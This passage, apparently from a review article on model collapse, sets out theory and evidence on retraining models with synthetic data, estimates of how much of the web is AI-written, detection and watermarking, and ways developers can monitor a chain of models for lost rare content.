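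Batch size matters as well as the real share. If each batch is as large as the whole existing pool, w is always one half, and the criterion becomes that the real shares sum to infinity. Even a share that falls as 1/t meets this criterion.

### Why convergence slows when most new data are synthetic

If the real share r is constant and the batches are equal, multiplying the factors 1 − r/t together shows that the gap left by old errors shrinks as t^(−r), so its square shrinks as t^(−2r). The square of ordinary sampling error shrinks as 1/t. The slower of the two determines the overall rate. When r is above one half, sampling error shrinks more slowly, so the estimate improves at the same rate as one based only on real data. When r is below one half, old errors shrink more slowly, so the estimate's squared error falls only as t^(−2r).

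| Synthetic share of each batch | How many times larger the pool must be to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2 |
| 50% | Slightly more than 2 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 32 |
| 99% | About 10^15 |

The error can even rise at first. A simulation by Turgeman and Tirer started with 20 real readings and used batches of 10. When 90% of each batch was synthetic, the squared error of the mean rose by 25% before it began to fall. When the batches contained no real readings, it rose by 74% and never fell.

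A reliable detector of synthetic data would help most when most of the data are synthetic but plenty of real data still arrive. With a million readings in the pool and 90% to 95% of each batch synthetic, deleting every synthetic reading would improve the estimate as much as having about 1,000 times as much information in the pool. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the benefit stays limited no matter how large the pool grows.

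These findings don't contradict the result on strong model collapse, in which any fixed share of synthetic data keeps the error from falling below some level. That result assumes that the synthetic labels always follow the same wrong rule. Here a newly fitted model supplies the synthetic data in each generation, so the data improve along with the model.

Under accumulate, adding one new real example per generation makes the estimates converge, whereas under replace it only keeps a model from getting stuck. The estimates converge because the real example is a constant share, 1/n, of each batch of n. Convergence can be very slow, though. With n = 100, halving the squared error would take a pool 2^50 times as large.

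Turgeman and Tirer also retrained a small diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 images. With any constant share of real images in the new batches, FID stayed better than at the start, and larger shares gave better FID. When most of the new images were synthetic, however, FID eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that better training or a larger model might fix this. With no new real images, FID never improved, but it didn't grow without limit.

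Systematic errors are another possible explanation. Suppose half of every batch of medical notes is real, and the model writes about the rare condition a fifth as often as its training notes do. The condition's share of the pool, s, then settles where

s = 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.2s

which gives 0.56%. The share no longer falls to zero, but it never returns to 1% either. Turgeman and Tirer's convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, because fitting a bell curve to a large enough pool has no such bias.

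### Weighting real and synthetic data differently

A developer who can tell real data from synthetic can give them different weights. Hengzhi He, Shirong Xu and Guang Cheng showed in 2025 that the best weight can involve the golden ratio. The blood pressure example gives a simple case. In each generation, the developer collects n new real readings, draws n synthetic ones from the last model, and discards everything older. The real average gets weight w and the synthetic one 1 − w. If a set of n real readings has one unit of squared error, then

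new error = w² + (1 − w)²(1 + old error)

The synthetic average has the old model's error plus its own sampling error, so its error is 1 + old error. In the long run the new and old errors are equal, and the error is smallest when w = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, which is one divided by the golden ratio. That smallest error is also about 0.618, compared with 0.667 for equal weights and 1 for using only the new real readings.

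The synthetic readings help here because they carry information from earlier real readings that the developer has discarded. A developer who kept the real readings could do better by averaging them alone, with an error of 0.5 after two generations and 0.1 after ten. The weighting is therefore useful mainly when old data are no longer available. Turgeman and Tirer object that no one can yet reliably tell real data from synthetic on the open web, so their own analysis pools them.

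### When discarding old data is better

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, show that a model can keep improving even if it discards all earlier data and never learns which of its new examples are real. They study a simplified language model that estimates how probable each next word is. Let R₀ be the expected squared error of the first model, which trains on n₀ real examples. If generation t trains on nₜ examples, with a real share of rₜ, its error is exactly

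Rₜ = (n₀/nₜ)R₀ + (1 − 1/nₜ)(1 − rₜ)²Rₜ₋₁

The first term is new sampling error, and the second is old error, which enters only through the synthetic data. If the training sets are large but stay the same size, the long-run error is 1.33 times R₀ when a constant 50% of the data is real, and about 5.3 times R₀ when 10% is. If the sets keep growing, the error eventually falls to zero with any constant share of real data.

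When each set replaces the last, the error still goes to zero if the real share falls as 1/t and the sets grow as t². When data accumulate, a share of 1/t fails even if the batches grow this way, and Bakshi and Chakraborty's simulations confirm this. The same criterion explains both results. With replacement, each set is all of the training data, so w is 1 and only the sum of the real shares has to be infinite. With accumulation, each new set makes up a smaller part of the pool, and the output of the early, less accurate models stays in it.

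The table compares the schemes for the blood pressure average, with the same number of new readings in each generation. The errors are expected squared errors for large n, given as multiples of the first model's.

| Scheme | Tenth model | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Replace, no new real data | 10 | Grows without limit |
| Fixed training budget, no new real data | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Accumulate, no new real data | 1.55 | 1.64 |
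| Replace, half of each set real | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Accumulate, half of each batch real | 0.33 | Falls to zero |

Accumulation is better in both comparisons because the sets don't grow. When the sets grow, replacing them can be better, as long as every set contains enough real data.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove, much more generally, that improvement requires new real data. Suppose the new data depend on P only through the original real data, as a model's output does. Then for any estimate based on the new data, some estimate based on the original data alone is at least as good on average. This still holds if the developer keeps the original data.

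The theorem is compatible with the kernel density experiments by Kazdan and colleagues, in which accumulated synthetic data sometimes lowered the loss. The synthetic points filled gaps between the real ones and made the fitted curve smoother. Synthetic data can improve a particular method, such as one whose bumps are too narrow, but the theorem implies that some other method, such as one with wider bumps, could have done as well without the synthetic data.

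Bakshi and Chakraborty's experiment with a GPT-2 model and Wikipedia film plots gives weaker support. Perplexity rose steeply when each model trained only on the previous one's output, even though the synthetic sets grew. It stayed far lower when real data were present. But they describe the same setting as 25% new real text in one place and 75% in another, and they contradict themselves about which setting improved, so the experiment can't show how much real text a language model needs to keep improving.

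### Errors carried forward in diffusion models

The earlier guarantees for diffusion models start from the error in the learned score. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, follow this error through repeated retraining. Each generation trains on a new mixture in which a constant share r is real data and the rest comes from the current model.

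The χ² divergence measures the mismatch as the average of (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)² over examples x drawn from P. If a fraction r of the mixture is real data, the mixture's difference from P is 1 − r times the model's for every example, so its divergence is (1 − r)² times as large. The divergence is about 0.0065 for the original synthetic medical notes, and mixing them with an equal number of real notes reduces it to about 0.0016.

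Each round of training then adds a new error. Khelifa and colleagues prove that, if the score errors are small, the total divergence is roughly a weighted sum of the errors from all rounds so far. An error from m rounds ago counts (1 − r)^(2m) times as much as a new one, where r is the fraction of real data. After ten rounds, about 12% of an error's contribution remains if 10% of the data is real, and about a millionth remains if half is.

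This result holds up to constant factors and an additional bias term. It also requires the squared score errors to have a finite sum over all generations, so each model must eventually learn its training data better than the models before it. If the score error never falls below some fixed level, the divergence also keeps returning above a fixed level. This agrees with the example where the rare condition stays at 0.56%. Turgeman and Tirer's estimates can converge because their sampling error shrinks as the pool grows.

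In an experiment that retrained a diffusion model on five clusters of points in ten dimensions, the clusters stayed intact for 20 generations when 90% of the data were real. With 10% real data, they spread out and blurred together. Errors in a diffusion model can therefore scatter its output, whereas repeated sampling from a bell curve makes the curve narrower.

Most theorems on diffusion models give only an upper limit on the error in the samples. Khelifa and colleagues also prove a lower limit, which depends on how much of the score error affects the finished sample. Some errors made while removing noise cancel out before the end, but in their tests on images, errors that depended on the image usually affected the result. In the worst case, the number of training examples needed to make the score error small enough for these theorems to apply grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

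### Models that train on one another

In the cases discussed so far, each model learns only from real data and the output of its own predecessors. A model trained on web data also learns from the output of other developers' models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first's output. A source of real data has only outgoing arrows, as does a model that its developer no longer updates.

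These sources are stable because they don't change from round to round. Wu and colleagues prove that a model collapses if it can't be reached from any stable source by following the arrows, and that any model that learns from it, directly or through others, also collapses. By collapse they mean that a model's error becomes much larger than it would be with the same amount of real data. They prove this for linear regression and, when samples are large, for a wide class of models fitted by minimising an average loss.

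Suppose that in each generation model A trains only on its own output, as under replace, while model B trains on equal amounts of real data and A's output. A's squared error grows without limit. B's error includes a quarter of A's, so it also grows without limit despite the real data. If B had instead mixed the real data with its own output, its error would have levelled off at 1.33 times that of the first-generation model.

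Adding an arrow from B to A would stabilize both models, because real information would then reach A through B and the errors would stop growing. A third model, C, would also be stable even if it trained only on B's output.

A developer who collects new real data may therefore still be at risk from a model whose developer does not. The risk depends on whether that model is completely cut off from real data. This is unlikely for a model trained on the open web, but may be more likely in a small group of models that share specialised synthetic data, such as patient records.

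### Which generation guarantees survive replayed outputs

In the language generation game described earlier, the adversary shows the generator only real strings, and the generator must eventually produce only new, valid ones. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) also lets the adversary show the generator its own earlier outputs, including invalid ones.

The effect depends on how strong a guarantee the generator must meet. A uniform guarantee fixes in advance how many different examples the generator needs, whatever the target. A non-uniform guarantee lets that number depend on the target, but not on the order of the examples. Generation in the limit lets it depend on the order too. In proper generation, the generator must name one of the candidate languages, and every string in that language must be valid. The table shows whether each guarantee, if possible without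 replay, is always possible with it.

| Guarantee | Finitely many candidates | An infinite list of candidates | Any set of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-uniform | Yes | No | No |
| In the limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proper, in the limit | No | No | No |

The generator cannot protect itself by ignoring every example that matches an earlier output. The adversary can show one real string followed by an endless series of the generator's own outputs, from which the generator learns nothing. The adversary can also wait until the generator has produced a valid string before showing it as a real example, so ignoring every match would throw away real information.

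For uniform generation, Racca and colleagues solve this by limiting what the generator may output at the start, so that it can collect enough real examples before it produces new strings freely. It needs no more examples than it would without replay. The researchers compare their successful methods to data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering, which developers use to keep generated text out of later training sets.

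When the list of candidates is infinite and there is no replay, a generator can always reach a point where all its output is valid, after a number of examples that depends only on the target. For some lists, replay makes it impossible to fix that number from the target alone. The generator can still succeed eventually, and to do so it only needs to check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate.

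Proper generation can fail even with finitely many candidate languages, because the adversary may show any string from any language the generator has ever named. After one wrong guess, the adversary can therefore add an unlimited number of invalid strings to the data. Similarly, people can keep publishing a model's output long after the company that released it has replaced it with a better one.

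## Judging whether models are collapsing in practice

Whether a chain of models has collapsed depends partly on what "collapse" means. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers on the subject, which fall into three groups.

| Group | A model has collapsed if |
|---|---|
| Rising average error | its error on real data rises catastrophically (papers often don't define how much that is) |
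| | its error is at all higher than with real data alone |
| | its error grows without limit over the generations |
| Deformed distribution | its variety shrinks towards zero |
| | whole classes of example vanish or blend together |
| | rare examples disappear |
| | it produces examples that the real distribution could not |
| Less benefit from more data | its error falls with more data in a different way than it would with real data |

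Researchers can therefore agree on a result and disagree about whether it shows collapse. In one face-generation experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, synthetic images accumulated over the generations. FID, a measure of distance from real images, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because their definition included any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because their definition required error to keep growing. A developer planning fifty more rounds would care that FID had stopped rising, but the doubling would still matter to anyone who needs good faces.

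Definitions can also shift within a paper. *The Curse of Recursion* defined early and late collapse by changes in the shape of the distribution. Its theorem on bell curves, however, concerned the expected distance from the original curve, which grows because the mean drifts. In its language-model experiment, perplexity on real text rose and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result counts as collapse only because later models wrote text the first model would never have produced.

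### Whether the feared conditions are realistic

The most alarming results mostly come from the replace scheme, and Schaeffer and colleagues object that developers don't delete existing data after training a model. Old data, new real data and synthetic data accumulate, and the average error then usually stays bounded. Developers also filter their data better and use more of it with each generation. Meta, for example, trained its first three generations of Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens.

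Schaeffer and colleagues apply the same standard to reassuring results. One stability theorem assumes that each model starts from its predecessor's weights, but they know of no frontier model trained that way.

They also estimate how long collapse would take. If each generation is a random sample of D examples from the one before, they put the expected number of generations until only one type is left at a constant times D·H, where H is the entropy of the original distribution. Assuming about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. When there are many types, the formula seems to overstate the time. A standard result on genetic drift gives at most about 2D generations, however many types there are at the start, which is still far more models than anyone will train.

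However, this is the time until only one type remains, and rare types can vanish much sooner. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, a type that occurs once in the training data has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next generation, whether the data contain a thousand examples or a trillion. A larger data set protects types that occur many times, but it also contains more types that occur only once. If developers keep the old data, the example stays in the pool but may become too small a share of it for a model to learn.

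Averages over many runs can also hide what happens in one, as with the refitted bell curve, whose variance usually shrinks although the average over many runs stays at its original value, σ². *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* shows that the average error can mislead as well. If the mean is known and each generation re-estimates only the variance from n readings, the average squared error of the variance after T generations is

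[(1 + 2/n)^T − 1]·σ⁴

which grows without limit. With 100 readings and 100 generations, it is about 6σ⁴, mostly because of a few runs in which the variance has become very large. Someone who looked only at the average variance would see no change, and someone who looked only at the average error might think that variety was exploding. Since the web has only one history, what happens in a typical run matters more than either average.

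The two sides disagree less than their use of the word "collapse" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that average error won't rise catastrophically or without limit. They also expect models to lose some of the tails of the real distribution and some whole classes of example, although they can't say how many or how fast. Much depends on how much new text people still write.

### How much of the web is machine-written

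For the Pew Research Center report *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web taken between January 2021 and July 2026. The snapshots come from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers often use for training data. A detector called Open Pangram found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages in the July 2026 sample.

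The same detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, presumably almost all by mistake. The researchers also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of them. That figure is high largely because both detectors classed most pages as human. The agreement statistics imply that they disagreed on about half of the pages that at least one of them had flagged.

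Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a much higher estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They analyzed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of all pages and 32.8% of pages written only in English contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

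The correction works roughly as follows. Suppose a detector flags a share F of pages, catches a share s of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags a share f of the others. The true share of AI-written pages is then

(F − f)/(s − f)

Visokay and colleagues estimated the false alarm rate f from pages archived before 2022 and the detection rate s from collections of text with known authors. In those collections, Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English texts. If it also caught 72% in the Pew study and had a false alarm rate of 1%, the fact that it flagged 10% of pages would imply that about 13% were AI-generated.

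Most of the gap between the two estimates for English must therefore have other causes. The teams used different thresholds. Visokay and colleagues' threshold flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, so it was probably both more sensitive and more prone to false alarms. They also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. The true share for English could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

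The overall estimate of 24% has a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%, but that interval is reliable only if the model's assumptions are right. Visokay and colleagues used a second detector, Binoculars, for English, but it performed close to chance on web pages, so the estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram. For other languages, they assumed that Open Pangram catches 36% of AI-written text, a figure that comes from a single collection of text written by models from around 2023. If the detector actually catches 72%, the estimate for pages with no English falls from 17% to about 8.5%.

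Both studies find the same order among types of site, although their levels differ greatly.

| Type of site | Flagged by Open Pangram, English pages, 2026 (%) | Corrected estimate, all languages, August 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| .org | 4.6 | 14.6 |
| .edu | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| .gov | 0.8 | 5.8 |

AI text is also more common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that its share is 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most-linked ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Training mainly on well-linked sites could reduce the share of AI text in a dataset. But the least-linked sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor, and excluding them would remove human writing on subjects that the rest of the web may barely cover.

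New pages matter more than old ones for the next round of training. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled websites by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them, and found that about 35% of new sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Bestvater and colleagues also found 35%, for pages in the July 2026 snapshot with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The match is partly a coincidence, because the second figure covers almost four years of pages and the first covers only sites that were new in mid-2025. Only 10% to 15% of pages in the Pew samples had a publication date, and these may not be typical.

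Dolezal and colleagues also compared the meanings of web pages by representing each page as a list of numbers. On average, two AI-written pages were 33% more similar than two other pages. Months with more AI text had more similar pages overall (a correlation of 0.47), but any two quantities that rise over the same three years will tend to be correlated.

One study found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and the rate of false claims measured by human fact-checkers. But with 33 months of data, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

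Training data have changed too. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares web text from different years in several pretraining collections. Documents became longer and easier to compress, and four markers of language-model writing became more common. Some of this may be because the crawlers visited different pages. In the Pew samples, em dashes became about twice as common between 2023 and 2026 on pages published after ChatGPT's release. A language model trained on such pages learns the new rate whether people or models wrote them.

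### Detectors, watermarks and dated archives

A developer could try to delete machine-written pages before training, but detectors make more mistakes on some kinds of pages than on others. At the threshold Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of pages from before 2022 that mixed English with another language, though almost all of those pages must have been human-written. If 20% of such pages are now AI-written and the detector catches 72% of those, about 60% of the pages it flags would be human-written. Deleting the flagged pages would then leave less bilingual writing in the training data. The false alarms clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates trigger some of them.

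Better detectors exist, such as the commercial Pangram 4, which flagged only two pages as AI-written when Visokay and colleagues ran it on 20,100 pages from before 2022. On a standard collection of English texts, mostly from models of around 2023, their figures imply that it missed about 13% of the AI-written ones. Its developer charges by the word, so screening trillions of tokens would be expensive. A commercial detector can also fail on models unlike those it was trained to detect. Dolezal and colleagues found that an earlier version, Pangram v3, made no errors on texts longer than 50 words but didn't recognize text from two of OpenAI's oldest models. They used only 20 AI-written texts for each range of lengths, so by the reasoning behind the rule of three, the miss rate in any one range could be as high as 14%.

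Watermarking makes detection easier by changing how a model writes. In a common design, the developer uses a secret key to mark about half of the possible tokens at each step, and the model slightly favours the marked ones. Ordinary text would contain about 500 marked tokens in every 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 16. If the watermark raises this to 600, anyone with the key can identify the text as watermarked with near certainty. But the method detects only text from models whose developers use it, and paraphrasing can remove the mark. Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks easy to circumvent and suggest certifying human work cryptographically instead. Neither approach would label the text already on the web.

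Developers can avoid having to detect synthetic text by using old archives. If Common Crawl saved a page in 2021, a person almost certainly wrote it, regardless of the date on the page. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories already hold large collections from that period. Such text can protect the tails of older knowledge but contains nothing about a drug approved in 2025. Developers who need recent human text have to get it from a source that can vouch that people wrote it, such as a publisher or a hospital.

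Archives also provide a standard for judging new text. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a whole collection instead of single pages. They measure the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly the frequencies of rare phrases fall off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. Machine-written text tends to have less variety, fewer rare phrases and less disagreement. If f is the list of three measurements for the new collection, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of those measurements in text from before generative AI, the score is

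s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

If the measurements were independent and lay 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from their usual values, the score would be √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. Using the covariance matrix avoids counting the same change twice when two measurements are correlated.

Myakala and colleagues found that a simple threshold raised four times as many false alarms as intended. After they stabilized the covariance estimate and set the threshold on separate clean samples, the false alarm rate came close to the intended one, provided that they calibrated separately for each field. Legal, clinical and programming texts are naturally repetitive, so a general threshold could flag them as machine-written.

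The score measures how far a collection is from older human text, which isn't quite the same as how much of it a machine wrote. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* shows that web text has also changed for other reasons, and any such change could raise the score. It is unclear whether pruning text based on the score improves the downstream model. When Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned models on contaminated text, they found no loss of accuracy for pruning to repair, and pruning more text than was synthetic carried its own risk. Their tests were small, and none of the contamination came from repeated retraining.

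### What deployed models show

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that models have been improving, even though the machine-written share of the web has risen quickly since early 2023. If web contamination were causing general collapse, newer models should be getting worse.

This is good evidence that any harm from synthetic text hasn't outweighed the other sources of progress. It doesn't show that there was no harm, because nobody knows how well the same models would have done without the text. General improvement is also weak evidence that models have kept rare knowledge, because a model could become much better at mathematics and programming while losing details that appear on only one or two websites.

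Variety can also fall while capability rises. In the sampling tests described earlier, GPT-5.4 matched fewer of the requested distributions than the much older GPT-4o. But measurements on OLMo 2 showed that fine-tuning and preference training can reduce variety on their own, so GPT-5.4's result isn't evidence that machine-written web pages have damaged the models.

A cleaner test would train identical models on equal amounts of web text from different years, then ask them about facts that appeared only a few times before 2022. The models would need to be the same size because larger models generally remember more rare facts. They would also need to be tested before any preference training, which could change their answers for other reasons.

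Another open question is whether it helps that the web contains the output of many different models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* tested this with groups of one, two, four and sixteen small models. Each model in a group trained on an equal share of the data. After every round, the researchers pooled the models' output and divided it among them again. The single model did best at first because it had all the data, but over ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest average perplexity. The sixteen-model group started badly but improved over time.

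The benefit remained when the researchers replaced 10% of the synthetic text with real text, and when they sampled at random instead of using beam search. It also grew when they increased the model size from 125 million to 350 million parameters, which is still tiny by current standards.

In practice, there may be fewer distinct models than developers. The paper measures diversity by the effective number of models, e^(−Σ w log w), where w is each model's share of the output. If four models produced 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of all machine-written text, the effective number would be about 2.6. Even this would be too high if the four had been trained on mostly the same web pages, because the formula treats them as entirely different. Diversity among commercial models may therefore protect them from collapse less than the experiment suggests.

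### Monitoring a chain of models

Because collapse can take several forms, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest describing each chain with a set of measurements instead of a single verdict. A developer can take these measurements for every generation, starting with the model trained on real data.

The profile requires a fixed set of real test examples that no generation trains on. For text, pages archived before November 2022 are suitable. Models can be compared by their log-loss on the same pages, because the unknown entropy of the text cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. The developer also needs a smaller set of recent human text from a trusted source, because a model can keep its old knowledge and still learn a distorted picture of new subjects.

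Rare groups need their own scores because they barely affect the overall score. If each generation of the model answers a different set of questions, the developer needs about 300 questions per generation on a rare condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%. Asking every generation the same questions usually reduces this number, because it removes the differences in difficulty between sets.

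The developer should also measure factual accuracy separately from fluency, since a model can keep writing fluently after it starts getting facts wrong. Dolezal and colleagues checked websites with a procedure that would also work for model output. A language model extracts up to five checkable claims from each text, and people look for evidence and mark each claim as supported, refuted, disputed or impossible to verify. A fifth of the claims go to more than one person to measure how much the checkers agree. Tracking the unverifiable claims as well as the refuted ones would also help, because invented details about obscure subjects are often hard to refute.

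Variety is easiest to measure by counting. For the medical notes, the developer could draw 10,000 notes from each generation with the same prompts and sampling settings, then count how many conditions on a fixed list appear at all and how many appear less than half as often as they should. The sample size must stay the same, because larger samples contain more conditions even if the model hasn't changed. It also helps to measure the average similarity between notes, since a model might keep every condition but describe all its patients in the same way.

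If the profile gets worse, training a second model on the same data without the latest synthetic examples would show whether those examples caused the damage. This is expensive for a large model, but two smaller models, one trained with those examples and one without, could give an early indication.

Counting the members of a rare group can miss a loss within it. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained image models on small pictures of clothing. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Zhang and colleagues therefore track a rare group's most typical members separately from the group as a whole.

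Developers can also predict such losses without running the whole chain of generations many times. They first train separate models for a single generation, on data sets with different numbers of rare examples, and measure how often each model produces the rare group and its core. They then use the multinomial distribution to calculate, from what a model produces, the chance of every possible number of rare examples in the next training set. Alternating between these measurements and this calculation gives the chance of failure after six generations, where failure means that the core has lost more than half of its original share.

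The medical notes example shows why the chance of getting too few notes on the rare condition matters as well as the average number. Suppose each training set has 500 real notes and 500 synthetic ones, and the condition appears a fifth as often in a model's output as in its training set. In the long run, training sets contain five or six notes on the condition on average, but about 8% contain two or fewer. A model that needs at least three to learn the condition would therefore fail in about one generation in twelve, even though the average is above three.

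Zhang and colleagues fixed their predictions before running the full chains. For nine kinds of model on two-dimensional data, the predicted chance of failure after six rounds was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For a tenth kind, a standard diffusion model with a deterministic sampler, it was off by 16.4 points, because the model's response to its training data changed from one generation to the next. A short trial chain revealed this instability, so a developer should run one before relying on the method.

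The main experiments used only 128 examples per generation, so the error could be quite different for a large language model. The developer also has to choose which rare group to watch, and the method gives no warning about a group that nobody defined.
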